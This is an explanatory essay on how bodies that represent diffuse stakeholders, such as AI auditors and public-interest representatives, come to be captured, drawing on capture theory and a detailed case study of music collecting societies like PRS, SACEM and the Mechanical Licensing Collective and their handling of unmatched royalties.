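# How bodies that speak for the public in AI governance can avoid capture: lessons from copyright collecting societies

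## Who are diffuse stakeholders, and how is a body that speaks for them captured?

Diffuse stakeholders are large groups of people who each have a small stake in a decision and little reason to act on it alone. Bank customers, patients, songwriters and the users of an AI system can all be diffuse stakeholders. They usually deal with companies and governments through an intermediary, a body that acts on their behalf, such as a trade union, a consumer association or a collecting society. Collecting societies license copyright for many creators and publishers and pay them the proceeds. An intermediary is captured when its decisions steadily shift towards an interest other than the one it exists to serve. Legislators, companies and campaigners are now proposing or setting up intermediaries for the people whom AI affects, and the long record of collecting societies offers some guide to how such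 bodies fail and what keeps them serving the people they represent.

### Why nobody contests a loss of £20 million

Suppose a company changes its terms, and two million customers each lose £10 as a result. The company gains £12 million and the customers lose £20 million in total, so the change does £8 million more harm than good. Any customer may object, but objecting costs £50 in time, paperwork and advice. Even a customer who won a full refund would end up £40 worse off than if they had not objected, so nobody objects.

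Making it cheaper to object does not solve the problem. Suppose a £2 million campaign would certainly reverse the decision, and the organisers ask each customer for £1. Everyone would get back ten times what they put in, but each customer gets the £10 whether or not they paid, provided that enough others did. If the campaign's chance of success rises evenly with its budget, one customer's pound raises that customer's own expected refund by one two-thousandth of a penny (£10 divided by two million). The company holds the whole £12 million stake, so spending £1 million on lawyers and lobbyists is worthwhile whenever it raises the company's chance of winning by more than one in twelve.

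The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in general terms in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people in a large group will not act for their common interest, even if they all agree on what it is, unless someone compels them or separately rewards those who contribute. A shared aim is a public good, meaning that once anyone in the group enjoys it, nobody can feasibly withhold it from the rest. Members can therefore benefit while others bear the cost, which is called free riding. Olson pointed out that, despite patriotism, no major state in modern history had funded itself through voluntary contributions.

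Olson also considered the objection that a sensible member would pay for fear that others would stop paying too. He replied that in a large organisation nobody notices one missing subscription, so it doesn't affect what anyone else does. He ended the book with the groups that "suffer in silence", including consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers in the United States, who had urgent common interests but no effective lobby.

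Many large groups do organise, though. Oliver (2014) argued that the empirical research contradicts Olson on group size, and that this makes sense because a larger group has more resources and more potential contributors. Much depends on how evenly the stakes are spread. If a hundred of the two million customers were businesses that each lost £100,000, those hundred could fund the £2 million campaign at £20,000 each and still be much better off, while everyone else would benefit without contributing. In a 1971 appendix, Olson discussed another solution that other writers had proposed, in which a "political entrepreneur", such as a politician seeking votes, organises the group from outside. Both answers are plausible, but both leave the group dependent on someone whose interests differ from those of the ordinary member.

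### The principal-agent problem

If the customers do form an association, it might collect £1 from each of them, bargain with the company and win £6 million, or £3 each. A tougher negotiator might have got £10 million, or £5 each. The association's staff may know whether the settlement was a good one, but the customers do not and cannot easily find out.

Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal (here the customers) relies on an agent (the association) whose effort and information the principal cannot fully observe. This matters even when the agent is honest, because customers cannot tell from the result whether a negotiator gave up early or got as much as possible.

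The problem is worse when the stakes are small. If the weak settlement cost each customer £2, no customer will spend £50 investigating it, and anyone who did would be doing the work for two million others. Watching the intermediary is itself a public good, so customers free ride on that too, even though the association was meant to solve free riding. The economist George Stigler made the same point about voters in *The theory of economic regulation* in 1971: when a policy benefits one group and injures everyone else slightly, it does not pay everyone else "to discover this and act against the policy". The company, meanwhile, has saved £4 million and could give the chief negotiator a well-paid job for a small part of that.

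### What capture means, and what would prove it

Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its state regulation, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. As ProMarket (2021) recounts, he drew on Olson for the idea that a compact group of producers will organise better than scattered consumers. He added that politicians need votes and resources. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, while the public that gains from the refusal barely notices. Stigler's article became closely identified with the theory of capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in it.

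Stigler's evidence was mixed. He compared the weight limits that 48 American states set for four-wheel trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were higher where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where railway hauls were long, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation. His second test, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave much weaker results, which he admitted were "not robust". In both tests he inferred the purpose of a rule from who gained by it.

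Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, objected to exactly that step. Nearly every rule leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. In their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

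- set out a model of the public interest that is specific enough for evidence or argument to defeat it
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry acted, and meant to act, with enough effect to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the older the Commission grew, the more it would take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one interested lawyer expected capture.

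The test may be too strict for any case to pass. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding. It notes that Carpenter and Moss concede in their footnotes that even the Civil Aeronautics Board, the case they think comes closest, is not proven. Stigler had observed that this board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry, had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Three decades without a new entrant is suspicious, but it does not show who was responsible. The strict standard seems right for accusing a particular body. Someone designing a new body needs less evidence, because it is reasonable to guard against a route of capture before anyone has proved that it was used.

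Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public still gains from the regulation, though less than it should, and strong if the public would be better off without it. If the company's influence explains why members of the customers' association got £3 rather than £5, the capture is weak, because they still made £2 on their £1 subscription, and the association is worth repairing. If it had settled for 50p, the capture would have been strong, because members would have been better off not joining.

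### Three routes of capture

The most familiar form of capture is by the party that the body deals with directly. For a collecting society this is the licensee, such as a broadcaster or streaming service that pays for music. For an auditor it is the auditee, the company or system under examination. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes how this can happen without bribery. Companies prefer auditors who reach favourable conclusions, so they "opinion-shop" for a lenient one, and auditors who want more work learn which conclusions companies welcome. Companies can also disclose information selectively. Better-resourced companies can shape the criteria and metrics of an audit and decide which auditors get privileged access.

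Capture can also come from inside, through the largest members or funders. A hundred businesses that pay for a campaign on behalf of two million people will expect a say in how it ends, and the staff know which funders the office could not survive losing. Larger firms do not always get more, however. Stigler found that when the US government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because political decisions gave small firms more weight than the market did. The influence of large members therefore depends a good deal on whether votes are counted per member or weighted by turnover, and on who could manage without the body.

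The remaining route to capture is through the body's own staff and leaders. In *Oligarchy*, the sociologist Robert Michels studied European socialist parties and trade unions before the First World War, which had strong ideological reasons to stay democratic. He called organisation "the weapon of the weak in their struggle with the strong", but described how leaders come to control it. Ten thousand members cannot deliberate together, so they appoint delegates. The delegates' work grows technical, and members with jobs of their own can no longer follow it. They rely on summary reports, until their control becomes "purely fictitious" and the leaders are too experienced to replace.

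Michels was good at spotting how leaders use that position. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned their seats after a quarrel with the party's rank and file over the general strike. The voters reelected all but three, and the deputies returned stronger than before. His evidence consists largely of episodes like this, chosen to illustrate his argument, along with some dubious remarks about national character. It supports a tendency better than it supports the "iron law" he became famous for.

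His account is also hard to reconcile with Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent. The schools that trained party officials, for instance, widened the gulf between leaders and members without anyone intending it. Such a gulf is a warning sign, but a claim of capture by the staff should rest on something the staff did, such as rewriting the election rules or keeping the accounts from members.

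### Why exit and voice are weak

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two ways people discipline an organisation that is failing them. They can leave (exit), or they can stay and complain, vote or campaign within it (voice). Olson relied on something like exit when he wrote that organisations often perish if they do nothing for their members. Exit works as a check only if members can tell the organisation is failing, have somewhere else to go, and take enough money with them to harm it.

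Diffuse stakeholders tend to lack all of these. An association loses £1 when one customer quits. If it is the only association, that customer gives up a £3 refund for a protest that nobody will notice. People who never joined the intermediary that represents them cannot leave it.

Voice works little better, because attending a meeting or reading a set of accounts takes time worth far more than the £2 at issue. Michels described participation in political parties as a steep pyramid. Enrolled members made up between a tenth and a thirtieth of a party's voters, far fewer came to meetings regularly, and about six people sat on the executive committee.

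Both tools work well for large players. A member that supplies a third of a society's income can credibly threaten to leave, and it can pay someone to attend every committee meeting. An auditee that dislikes its auditor can hire another. The threat of exit then disciplines the intermediary on behalf of the wrong party, and a reform that only makes leaving easier may strengthen those who already had more power.

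### Two AI cases: the audit body and the public-interest representative

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect these problems in AI. It argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, where companies know much more than their regulators, and where a few firms hold most of the resources, and it counts AI as a prime example. Two kinds of intermediary, with different jobs, are meant to act for the public in AI governance.

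An audit body is an outside organisation that assesses an AI developer or system and reports what it finds. It claims to tell the public, customers and regulators reliably whether a system meets the standard. California's SB 813 of 2026 provides for auditors of this kind, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). They hold a designation from the state, which is official recognition that lets a private body perform a public function. Part of the case for private bodies is the risk that a government regulator would be captured. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that leading AI firms could gain influence over a central regulator, and so could professions with an interest in resisting AI, from law to healthcare. The worry is fair, but it applies just as much to a private auditor if the companies it examines are free to choose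 and pay it.

A public-interest representative is a person or organisation with a seat, funding or legal standing to argue for the public when others make or enforce the rules. Such a representative claims to speak for people who have no part in deciding what the rules should be. Nadesan (2023), in *Friction and AI Governance*, found that the two private bodies leading the work on standards for the EU's AI Act had no mechanism for civil society to take part.

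Nadesan's model for opening a closed process comes from CEDAW, the United Nations convention on women's rights, under which a committee reviews each country every four years. IWRAW, an organisation founded in 1986, began with a newsletter explaining the process to local women's groups. It later helped them write reports, booked their flights and accompanied them to Geneva. The example shows that an intermediary can get people into a closed process without first making them experts. Nadesan says less about how the local groups would know if IWRAW began to steer them.

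Auditors and representative bodies fail in different ways, so the evidence of capture differs too. A lenient audit gives a false or incomplete account of a system, which a second auditor with the same access could in principle expose. A captured representative takes positions that the people represented would reject if they knew about them. Detecting this requires asking those people, because inspecting the system will not reveal it.

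Collecting societies are a useful comparison partly because they do some of both jobs, measuring how often others use a work and bargaining over the price. They are also old, numerous and closely regulated, in the European Union through a 2014 directive. Above all, their failures can be measured in money. An unpaid royalty is a specific sum owed to a specific person, which makes it much easier to state the interest the body exists to serve, the first thing Carpenter and Moss ask for. The comparison is weakest on consent. A songwriter normally gives a collecting society a mandate, the authority to license and collect on the songwriter's behalf, whereas a person whose loan application was turned down by an AI system has given nobody a mandate.

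## How does a collecting society work?

A songwriter in Lyon has no practical way to find out that a café in Leeds is playing their song, or to bill the café for it. So the songwriter joins SACEM, the French society for songwriters, composers and music publishers, and gives it a mandate to license their songs. SACEM has a reciprocal agreement with its British counterpart, PRS for Music (PRS), so PRS can license the song in Britain and send the proceeds to SACEM. Societies with such agreements call each other sister or affiliated societies.

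### From the café to the songwriter

The café needs a licence to play music to its customers, and a personal streaming account is not enough (Reed Smith, *Licensing of music in the UK hospitality industry*). PRS sells it a blanket licence, which covers the whole catalogue for a set period at a single price. The price comes from a tariff, a published scale of charges for each kind of business. *WIPO-BCC Advanced Training Course* (Mottram, 2019) describes tariffs based on floor space, capacity or admissions. Since 2018 PRS has sold these licences through a joint company with PPL, the society for performers and record companies, so the café can license both the song and the recording in one purchase.

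Under a blanket licence, the café doesn't have to record what it plays, so PRS receives a lump sum but no list of songs. PRS prefers to count every play (a census) or, failing that, a representative sample. Where it considers both too expensive, it uses similar data from somewhere else (an "analogy"). As of December 2024, PRS allocated 29% of public performance revenue by census, 18% by sample and 53% by analogy, according to PRS for Music's *PRS Distribution Policy Guide*. PRS argues that perfect accuracy could in some cases cost more than the licence fees bring in.

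Recorded music in cafés, pubs and restaurants mostly falls under the analogy. Market researchers visit some licensed premises and write down what is playing. PRS then works out which mix of radio and television stations best resembles the researchers' lists, and pays for the songs those stations broadcast. The lists themselves do not enter the final calculation. A song that cafés love but the chosen stations ignore earns nothing from this pool, while a radio hit earns money from cafés that never played it. (If the café simply has the radio on, PRS uses a separate pool and audience research on which stations people hear in public places.)

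PRS then matches the titles and names in the broadcast data to its database of registered works, first by software and then by hand if the use of a work is worth at least £3. Some money is never matched to an owner. PRS divides the rest among each song's writers and publishers in the proportions they have agreed, though publishers can normally take no more than half.

The songwriter's payment is therefore:

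(licence fees − PRS's costs) × (plays of the song ÷ all plays in the data) × the songwriter's share − SACEM's deductions

Suppose 1,000 cafés each pay £200 for the songwriting part of their licence, and the broadcast data contains 77,000 plays, including 100 of this song.

| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fees | 1,000 × £200 | £200,000 |
| PRS's costs | 23% | −£46,000 |
| Money to distribute | | £154,000 |
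| Value of one play | £154,000 ÷ 77,000 | £2 |
| Royalties for the song | 100 × £2 | £200 |
| Publisher's share | 50% | −£100 |
| Songwriter's share, sent to SACEM | | £100 |
| SACEM's costs | 2% of £100 | −£2 |
| SACEM's social and cultural fund | 5% of £100 (assumed) | −£5 |
| Songwriter's payment before tax | | £93 |

PRS for Music's *Administration rates* lists the 23% rate for recorded music, and SACEM's *Comprendre mes documents de répartition* lists the 2% charge on money from PRS. The other inputs are illustrative. The cafés paid about £260 for the song before deductions. Of this, the publisher received £100, the songwriter £93, PRS £60 and SACEM £7. Each café contributed about 9p to the songwriter's payment.

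Payment is also slow. PRS normally pays in July for music played between January and March, and SACEM makes its own payments in January, April, July and October. The songwriter will therefore probably wait until October to be paid for January plays.

### What the deductions pay for

Money from cafés is expensive to collect because it comes from many small payers. SACEM charges members 24% on music in French shops but 9% on online use, and PRS charges 8% on online licences that cover several European countries. According to PRS for Music's *Annual Transparency Report* (2026), costs took 10.4% of PRS's £1.25 billion income in 2025, less than half the rate on café music. A society's average is therefore a poor guide to what any one member pays.

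PRS also kept its raised rates for broadcasting and public performance for an extra year to cover a deficit from past distribution errors. Since PRS applies the same distribution rules to members of sister societies, the songwriter in Lyon helped to pay for those errors despite never having joined PRS.

PRS and SACEM fund their social and cultural work differently. In 2025, PRS gave £2.9 million to a members' benevolent fund and a music foundation. The money came from interest on royalties awaiting payment, and PRS uses only its own members' share of that interest for these gifts. SACEM deducts money from the royalties themselves and spends it on things like grants and allowances for older members. In the sample statement in its guide, costs and the social and cultural deduction together reduce a payment of €186.66 by about 20%, to €149.67. The grants and allowances may be good uses of the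 money, but they also move it between members, since only those who meet SACEM's conditions on age and length of membership can receive an allowance.

### Why songwriters founded SACEM

SACEM grew out of a dispute over a glass of sugared water. Albinsson (2014), in *A Costly Glass of Water*, found in the court archives that Café Morel refused to serve the songwriter Ernest Bourget in May 1847 because his order was too cheap for an evening with music. Bourget wrote the next day to forbid the café's singers to perform his songs, then sued both Café Morel and Les Ambassadeurs, a café in Paris. The court banned Morel from using the songs but acquitted the proprietor of Les Ambassadeurs. SACEM Luxembourg's *Our Mission* instead repeats the traditional story, in which Bourget refused to pay his bill at Les Ambassadeurs, where musicians were performing his work.

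The two cafés performed the songs again the following summer. This time someone wrote down the titles, three at one café and four at the other, and the court ordered each proprietor to pay Bourget 300 francs. Morel appealed, lost in April 1849 and had to pay another 500 francs. To enforce his rights against two cafés, Bourget had needed three hearings and someone to record which songs were performed.

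In March 1850 Bourget, two composers and a publisher set up a collecting agency, which SACEM replaced in February 1851. Albinsson argues that a society became worthwhile once its likely revenue could cover its transaction costs, meaning the cost of finding out who plays what, agreeing terms and enforcing them. The court awards helped because they showed that an unlicensed café might have to pay 500 francs, about twice a carter's annual wage. SACEM's membership rose from 43 at its foundation to 760 in 1858, and its annual collections rose from about 14,400 francs to 115,000 in a decade. That growth fits Albinsson's explanation, but a boom in musical cafés would have produced much the same figures.

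The pattern of collective management today also supports Albinsson. France's Ministère de la Culture notes that individual management still prevails in book publishing, but becomes very costly for broadcasts and for music in public places. An author can negotiate with one publisher, but no rights holder can negotiate with every café that plays music.

### Why there is usually only one

If 1,000 songwriters each dealt separately with 1,000 cafés, they would need a million agreements. A single society needs a mandate from each songwriter and a licence for each café, or 2,000 agreements in total. If a rival took half the songwriters, every café would need a second licence, which would raise the total to 3,000. Both societies would also have to pay researchers to visit the same cafés.

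A full catalogue also strengthens the society's bargaining position. A café can drop one songwriter's work without its customers noticing, but it cannot easily do without nearly every song they know. The society can therefore charge more than competing songwriters could, which benefits its members. But the café faces a monopoly, and no one can tell from the price alone how much of the fee reflects saved effort and how much reflects market power.

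These savings are largely local, because someone has to visit the premises and chase payment, so societies tend to divide the world by country and exchange money through agreements like the one between PRS and SACEM. They also divide it by type of right. SACEM's first charter left stage works to an older society for dramatists, and PRS still leaves its members to license live performances of complete musicals themselves. But a society need not be a monopoly. The United States has several for songwriters, including ASCAP, BMI and SESAC, though a venue that wants the full repertoire has to deal with more than one.

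In exchange for these savings, members accept having few alternatives. EU law lets the songwriter in Lyon leave SACEM for a society in another member state, but the café in Leeds will still pay PRS. Moving would therefore change only the 2% deduction at the end of the chain, not the 23% or the distribution formula. If the songwriter withdrew from collective management altogether, they would have to track performances and enforce their rights themselves, as Bourget did. Members also largely give up the power Bourget won in 1847 to forbid a particular café to play their songs. PRS reported that it refused no licences in 2025.

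### Two legal types, and several kinds of member

In the European Union's *Directive 2014/26/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), legislators defined two kinds of body that do this work. Both manage copyright or related rights for more than one rightholder, for their collective benefit, as their sole or main purpose. The difference is in ownership and profit:

- In a collective management organisation, the members own or control the body, or it is not for profit, or both.
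- An independent management entity is for profit, and rightholders neither own nor control any part of it, directly or indirectly.

A not-for-profit foundation with no members can therefore be a collective management organisation, so the label does not guarantee that rightholders are in charge. The wording also seems to leave a gap, because a for-profit company in which songwriters held a small stake would not be an independent management entity and might not be a collective management organisation either. Music publishers who license their own rights fall outside both categories, as do managers who represent artists in dealings with a society but do not set tariffs, grant licences or collect money from users.

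The distinction matters because rightholders who own or control a society can vote to change it, while clients of an independent management entity can only rely on their contracts or leave. The directive also places fewer duties on these for-profit entities.

Members of the same society can have different interests. PRS represents more than 190,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, according to CISAC's *PRS for Music expands the reach of royalties across the industry*. Under the directive, anyone entitled to a share of the revenue by contract or by law is a rightholder, so publishers qualify as well as the people who write the music. Publishers have belonged to SACEM from the start. Albinsson recounts that they asked to join as soon as they heard of the plan, and that they had never tried to police the cafés themselves because they could not tell which songs were being sung where. Performers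 and record producers have separate rights in the recording, and some societies have both groups as members. A singer who did not write the song gets nothing from PRS and depends on PPL.

With a fixed pool of money, any rule that gives more to one group gives less to another, so even defensible rules, such as these two from PRS, are not neutral. Since 2019 PRS has allocated 80% of the royalties from most large pop concerts to the songs the headline act performs. If the headliner plays for 80 minutes and the support act for 40, the support act's songs now earn a fifth of the money. The earlier rule, based on time alone, would have given them a third. When a band plays an instrumental version of a song that originally had words, PRS treats the words as performed too, so the lyricist receives money that would otherwise go to the composer.

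### What a member cannot check

The songwriter could not check the payment by counting how often the Leeds café plays the song, because PRS for Music pays according to what radio and television stations broadcast. Anyone checking the usage data would need the researchers' lists, the choice of stations and the stations' logs. PRS explains the method in its guide without naming the stations or giving their proportions.

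Matching errors are even harder to see. If PRS credits a play to another song with the same title, the right songwriter sees only a slightly smaller payment. The money has gone to another member, so an accountant who checks the totals will find nothing missing. SACEM can check whether the payments it receives are credited to the right people, but the society that collects the money decides what each play was worth.

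Members can easily check that PRS has deducted its published rate, which is 23% for cafés, but they can't tell whether cafés cost that much to administer. In 2025, PRS could attribute £58.2 million of its costs directly to particular kinds of revenue. Its indirect costs, which include some tax withheld at source, were higher, at £71.6 million, and it uses a costing model to divide them among the kinds of revenue.

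The distribution formula depends on how much money is in the pool and how many plays it is divided among, and an individual songwriter has neither figure. PRS leaves the size of its pools out of the guide because some licence fees are confidential. A committee of the board sets the formula, and PRS says only that it "may consult" rightholders whom a change would materially affect.

While preparing the 2014 directive, the European Commission found that in some countries rightholders, especially foreign ones, could not properly check how societies collected, processed and distributed their money. France's Commission de contrôle des organismes de gestion des droits d'auteur et des droits voisins, the state body that oversees the societies, cites this finding in *Les obligations de transparence et d'information des organismes de gestion collective* (2025). It also reports that French rightholders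 now have formal ways to challenge a society or request an expert review, but seldom use them. They may be satisfied, or they may think the sums are too small to pursue. If PRS missed a tenth of the plays in the example above, the songwriter would lose about £9.

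## Why do royalties go unpaid, and who ends up with them?

A society can pay for the use of a song only if it can link the use to the song and the song to its owners. If either link is missing, the licensee has paid but the society does not know whom to pay. The music industry calls such money unmatched royalties, or the "black box". Each missing payment may be only a few pence, but by 2021 streaming services in the United States had built up about $424 million in unmatched royalties.

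### How royalties become unmatched

Even when a streaming service knows which recording it played, identifying the song can be hard. The songwriter's royalty belongs to the owners of the underlying song, which dozens of artists may have recorded. The service reports a title, an artist and usually an ISRC, a code that identifies one recording, and the society has to match these details to a song. If the code is missing, or the songwriter never linked that recording to the song, software has to compare titles and names, and many songs share a title.

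Even when a society has identified a song, it may not be able to pay out all the royalties. Suppose four people write a song in equal shares and only three of them register. The society can pay out 75% of the royalties and has to hold the rest. If the writers' claims add up to 120%, it may have to hold the money until they settle the dispute. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which collects streaming royalties for songwriters and publishers in the United States, tells members how much money is held up for each reason. Its *May 2026 Royalty Distribution Recap* (2026) uses "unmatched" for royalties from songs that haven't been identified, "unclaimed" for shares that nobody has registered and "in dispute" for royalties with conflicting claims.

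In *ARTISTS*, a guide for independent musicians, Houghton (2026) blames unpaid royalties on incomplete data from streaming platforms and on songs registered with the wrong splits or not at all. Houghton thinks much of the unpaid money belongs to independent creators. That is plausible, since part-time songwriters have to register their songs themselves, while large publishers employ people to do it.

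Foreign owners depend on more than one society to handle their data correctly. The songwriter in Lyon needs SACEM to send accurate details to PRS, and PRS to match them to British data. Some foreign owners also go unpaid because the law excludes them, which better data cannot fix. IFPI's *Standard Distribution Principles* (2021), written by the record industry's international trade body, tells societies to pay only for recordings that are eligible and protected. In July 2026 American music organisations asked the US Trade Representative to oppose an EU proposal which, according to SoundExchange's *Music Industry Organizations Urge USTR to Oppose EU Proposal* (2026), threatened nearly $300 million a year in royalties for American artists.

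When a sample misses a play, the money for that play goes to the owners of other songs. This loss never shows up as unmatched money, so the unmatched total understates what creators are missing. IFPI accepts some of this loss, since it asks societies to pay by actual use only where that is "economically reasonable".

The owners of much unmatched money can be found. The MLC's *May 2026 Member Updates* (2026) reports that the MLC matched just over 83% of that month's royalties at the first attempt. It collected about $75.7 million and paid out $56.5 million, leaving about a quarter unpaid. It paid another $7.6 million by comparing old usage data with newer registrations, and its match rates for 2021 and 2022 have reached 93–95%. If the first attempt in those years also matched about 83%, later work has found the owners of well over half the money that was unmatched at first.

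### What societies do with the money

A society can hold unmatched money to give the owners time to come forward. But someone benefits from the interest in the meantime, as the charities that PRS supports do. A society also cannot hold the money forever, and in the EU the 2014 directive limits how long it can.

A society can also spend unpaid royalties on a social or cultural fund like SACEM's. This keeps the money away from the highest earners, but the grants rarely go to the people whose songs earned it, and whoever runs the fund gains some power over members.

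The society can also use market-share division, which shares the money among the owners it has identified, usually in proportion to the royalties they have already received. This method costs little and needs no new information. It gives each large publisher roughly the right total if unmatched songs belong to much the same people as matched ones. However, it gives nothing to owners the society has not identified.

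### Why a large member may prefer not to look

Suppose a society holds £20 million in unmatched royalties and will divide them by market share. One publisher earned 40% of the matched royalties. The society could spend £1 million on further matching, which would return £15 million to small creators.

| | No further matching | £1 million of matching |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to small creators | £0 | £15 million |
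| Left to divide by market share | £20 million | £5 million |
| Publisher's 40% | £8 million | £2 million |
| Publisher's part of the matching cost | £0 | −£0.4 million |
| Publisher's net gain | £8 million | £1.6 million |

The search finds £15 for every £1 spent but leaves the publisher £6.4 million worse off, and the publisher knows exactly how much it stands to lose. If the small creators are 15,000 people each owed £1,000, most of them will not know that the money exists, and those who have never joined the society cannot vote on whether to look for it.

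The example assumes that members share the cost in proportion to their royalties, that the newly matched songs do not reduce the publisher's 40% share, and that none of the £15 million belongs to the publisher. The last assumption matters most. If the publisher owns a fraction *f* of the £15 million, matching leaves it with £15 million × *f* + £2 million − £0.4 million, which is more than £8 million only if *f* exceeds about 43%. If the publisher owns 40% of the unmatched songs, as it does of the matched ones, it loses only its £0.4 million share of the cost.

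The case against market-share division therefore depends on whether unmatched songs belong disproportionately to small creators. Houghton gives no figures for this, and unidentified owners are hard to count.

Large members can also reply that perfect matching would cost more than it recovers. Suppose £2 million of the remaining £5 million is spread over a million songs at £2 each, and checking each song costs £3 in staff time. The society would spend £3 million to return £2 million. PRS makes a similar judgement when it matches a use by hand only if that use is worth at least £3.

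That is a good reason to stop searching at some point, but the publisher would want to stop much sooner than the members as a whole would. It would vote against the round of matching that costs £1 million and finds £15 million, as well as the one that costs £3 million and finds £2 million. The cost of searching also isn't a reason to give what is left to the highest earners. The society could divide it equally, or spend it on helping people to register their songs.

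### How the Mechanical Licensing Collective works

In the United States, the Music Modernization Act of 2018 requires unclaimed mechanical royalties to be divided by market share. A service owes mechanical royalties to songwriters and publishers for reproducing a song, including when it streams the song on demand. Before the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) started work, streaming services and their consultants matched songs to their owners themselves, and money for the songs they could not match piled up, according to the trade magazine Billboard. Since January 2021, a service has been able to take one blanket licence for all songs, and the MLC has collected the money and looked for the owners.

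Unlike PRS, the MLC needs no mandate from those owners. It collects for every song that services use under the blanket licence, including songs by people who have never heard of it. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, designates the MLC and reviews that designation every five years.

To be designated, according to the MLC's website, a body must be a nonprofit created by copyright owners and have the endorsement and substantial support of the owners who together hold the greatest share of the licensing market. The MLC says it was the only candidate to meet all the conditions in 2019. The support requirement makes sense for a body that has to handle nearly every song, but it means a rival could hardly replace the MLC without the backing of large publishers.

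The statute gives publishers ten of the fourteen voting seats on the board and songwriters the other four. Songwriters hold five of the ten seats on the committee that draws up policy for unclaimed royalties, but the board has to approve what the committee proposes. Congress also required publishers to pass at least half of what they receive through market-share division on to songwriters.

The streaming services pay the MLC's running costs, so it does not deduct them from royalties. By June 2026 the services had paid a quarter of a billion dollars, according to DIMA's *U.S. Copyright Office's Redesignation of the MLC and DLC* (2026), a statement by the services' trade association. In the example above, this arrangement would save the publisher the £0.4 million but not the £6 million.

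### What happened to the $424 million

The MLC (2021) announced in February that 20 services had handed over $424,384,787 in royalties they had failed to match to copyright owners, for streams going back to 2007. Apple and Spotify supplied about three-quarters of the money. In return, the services became eligible for protection against some claims for past copyright infringement.

The total later fell to about $397 million, after regulators settled the royalty rates for 2018 to 2020 and the services recalculated what they owed. The MLC's *Historical Royalties* (2026) explains that the rates became final only in August 2023 and the corrected figures arrived by February 2024, so the MLC could not start paying for those three years until April 2024. Spotify's contribution was its own estimate of what it had not already paid under earlier legal settlements. For the years up to 2012, the MLC has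 paid out more than Spotify transferred, which shows the risk of letting a company estimate its own debt.

Music Business Worldwide's *The Mechanical Licensing Collective has distributed $3bn+ to songwriters and publishers* reported that by September 2025 the MLC had paid out more than $225 million of the historical royalties, or over 57%. That left about $170 million. Houghton warned in November 2026 that the MLC still held over $424 million and would start to share it out in April. His figure is therefore the original total, without subtracting what the MLC has paid since.

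It also confuses two pools of money: leftover royalties from the blanket licence, which date from January 2021 onwards, and historical royalties. The MLC's *Market Share Distributions* sets out a plan to start distributing the blanket licence money in April 2027. Each month the MLC will distribute one month's leftovers, with interest, separately for each service and type of subscription. It will distribute the historical royalties later.

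Suppose that in January 2021 one service's subscription plan produced $20 million in matched royalties and $1 million that remains unmatched. Every matched song gets an extra 5%, so a song that earned $2,000 gets another $100, one that earned $2 gets 10 cents, and a publisher with 40% of the matched royalties gets $400,000. A songwriter whose songs are all unmatched gets nothing.

Small creators who have registered their songs benefit from this rule, and dividing the money by service and by month should reflect listening habits more closely than using one overall market share. But most of the money will still go to the largest catalogues, whose owners are represented on a board where publishers have a ten-to-four majority.

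### Has the MLC followed the incentive?

So far the MLC has not behaved as the worked example would predict. The law required it to hold unmatched money for at least three years. The Copyright Office recommended waiting at least five years from when owners could first claim their works online, and the Songwriters Guild of America welcomed that advice in *U.S. COPYRIGHT OFFICE HANDS MUSIC CREATORS A VICTORY*. In 2023 the MLC's chief executive told Congress that it had distributed nothing by market share (Ahrend, 2023). As of November 2026 that was still true, and the planned start of these distributions is more than six years after the MLC began full operations.

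Three features of the American system may explain this patience. Publishers pay nothing for matching, the MLC's members can search the list of unmatched uses and propose matches, and the Copyright Office can advise and overrule the MLC. The evidence does not show which of these mattered.

Some benefit from delay, however. The Trichordist's *2026 Music Predictions*, on a blog critical of the MLC, puts the MLC's investment portfolio at $1.212 billion and says its 2023 tax return showed more investment income than operating costs. The MLC pays owners interest at a rate set by law, so someone has to decide what happens to anything it earns above that rate. In a letter to the Copyright Office, the Artist Rights Institute (2025) complained that the MLC would not answer questions about its investments candidly, and suggested that the Government Accountability Office, which audits public bodies for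 Congress, should examine it. The institute also doubted some of the MLC's matches, which matters because a match rate of 92% would include any matches that pay the wrong person.

A dispute over reclaimed rights gives the critics firmer evidence. American law lets songwriters take back rights that they signed away decades earlier. The MLC adopted a policy under which the former publisher could in some cases have kept receiving streaming royalties after the songwriter reclaimed the rights. The policy favoured publishers, who held most of the board's votes. Songwriters had to wait for a regulator to correct it. In July 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) rejected the MLC's reading of the law and ordered it to correct past payments. This still doesn't prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the MLC may have made an honest mistake about an awkward exception in the statute.

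The Copyright Office began its first periodic review of the MLC in January 2024 and ended it in June 2026 by continuing the MLC's designation. Most of the more than sixty comments it received strongly supported the MLC and its counterpart, which represents the streaming services (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026). The industry's support is meaningful because publishers and services disagree about many things, but the owners of unmatched songs are the least likely to know about a consultation.

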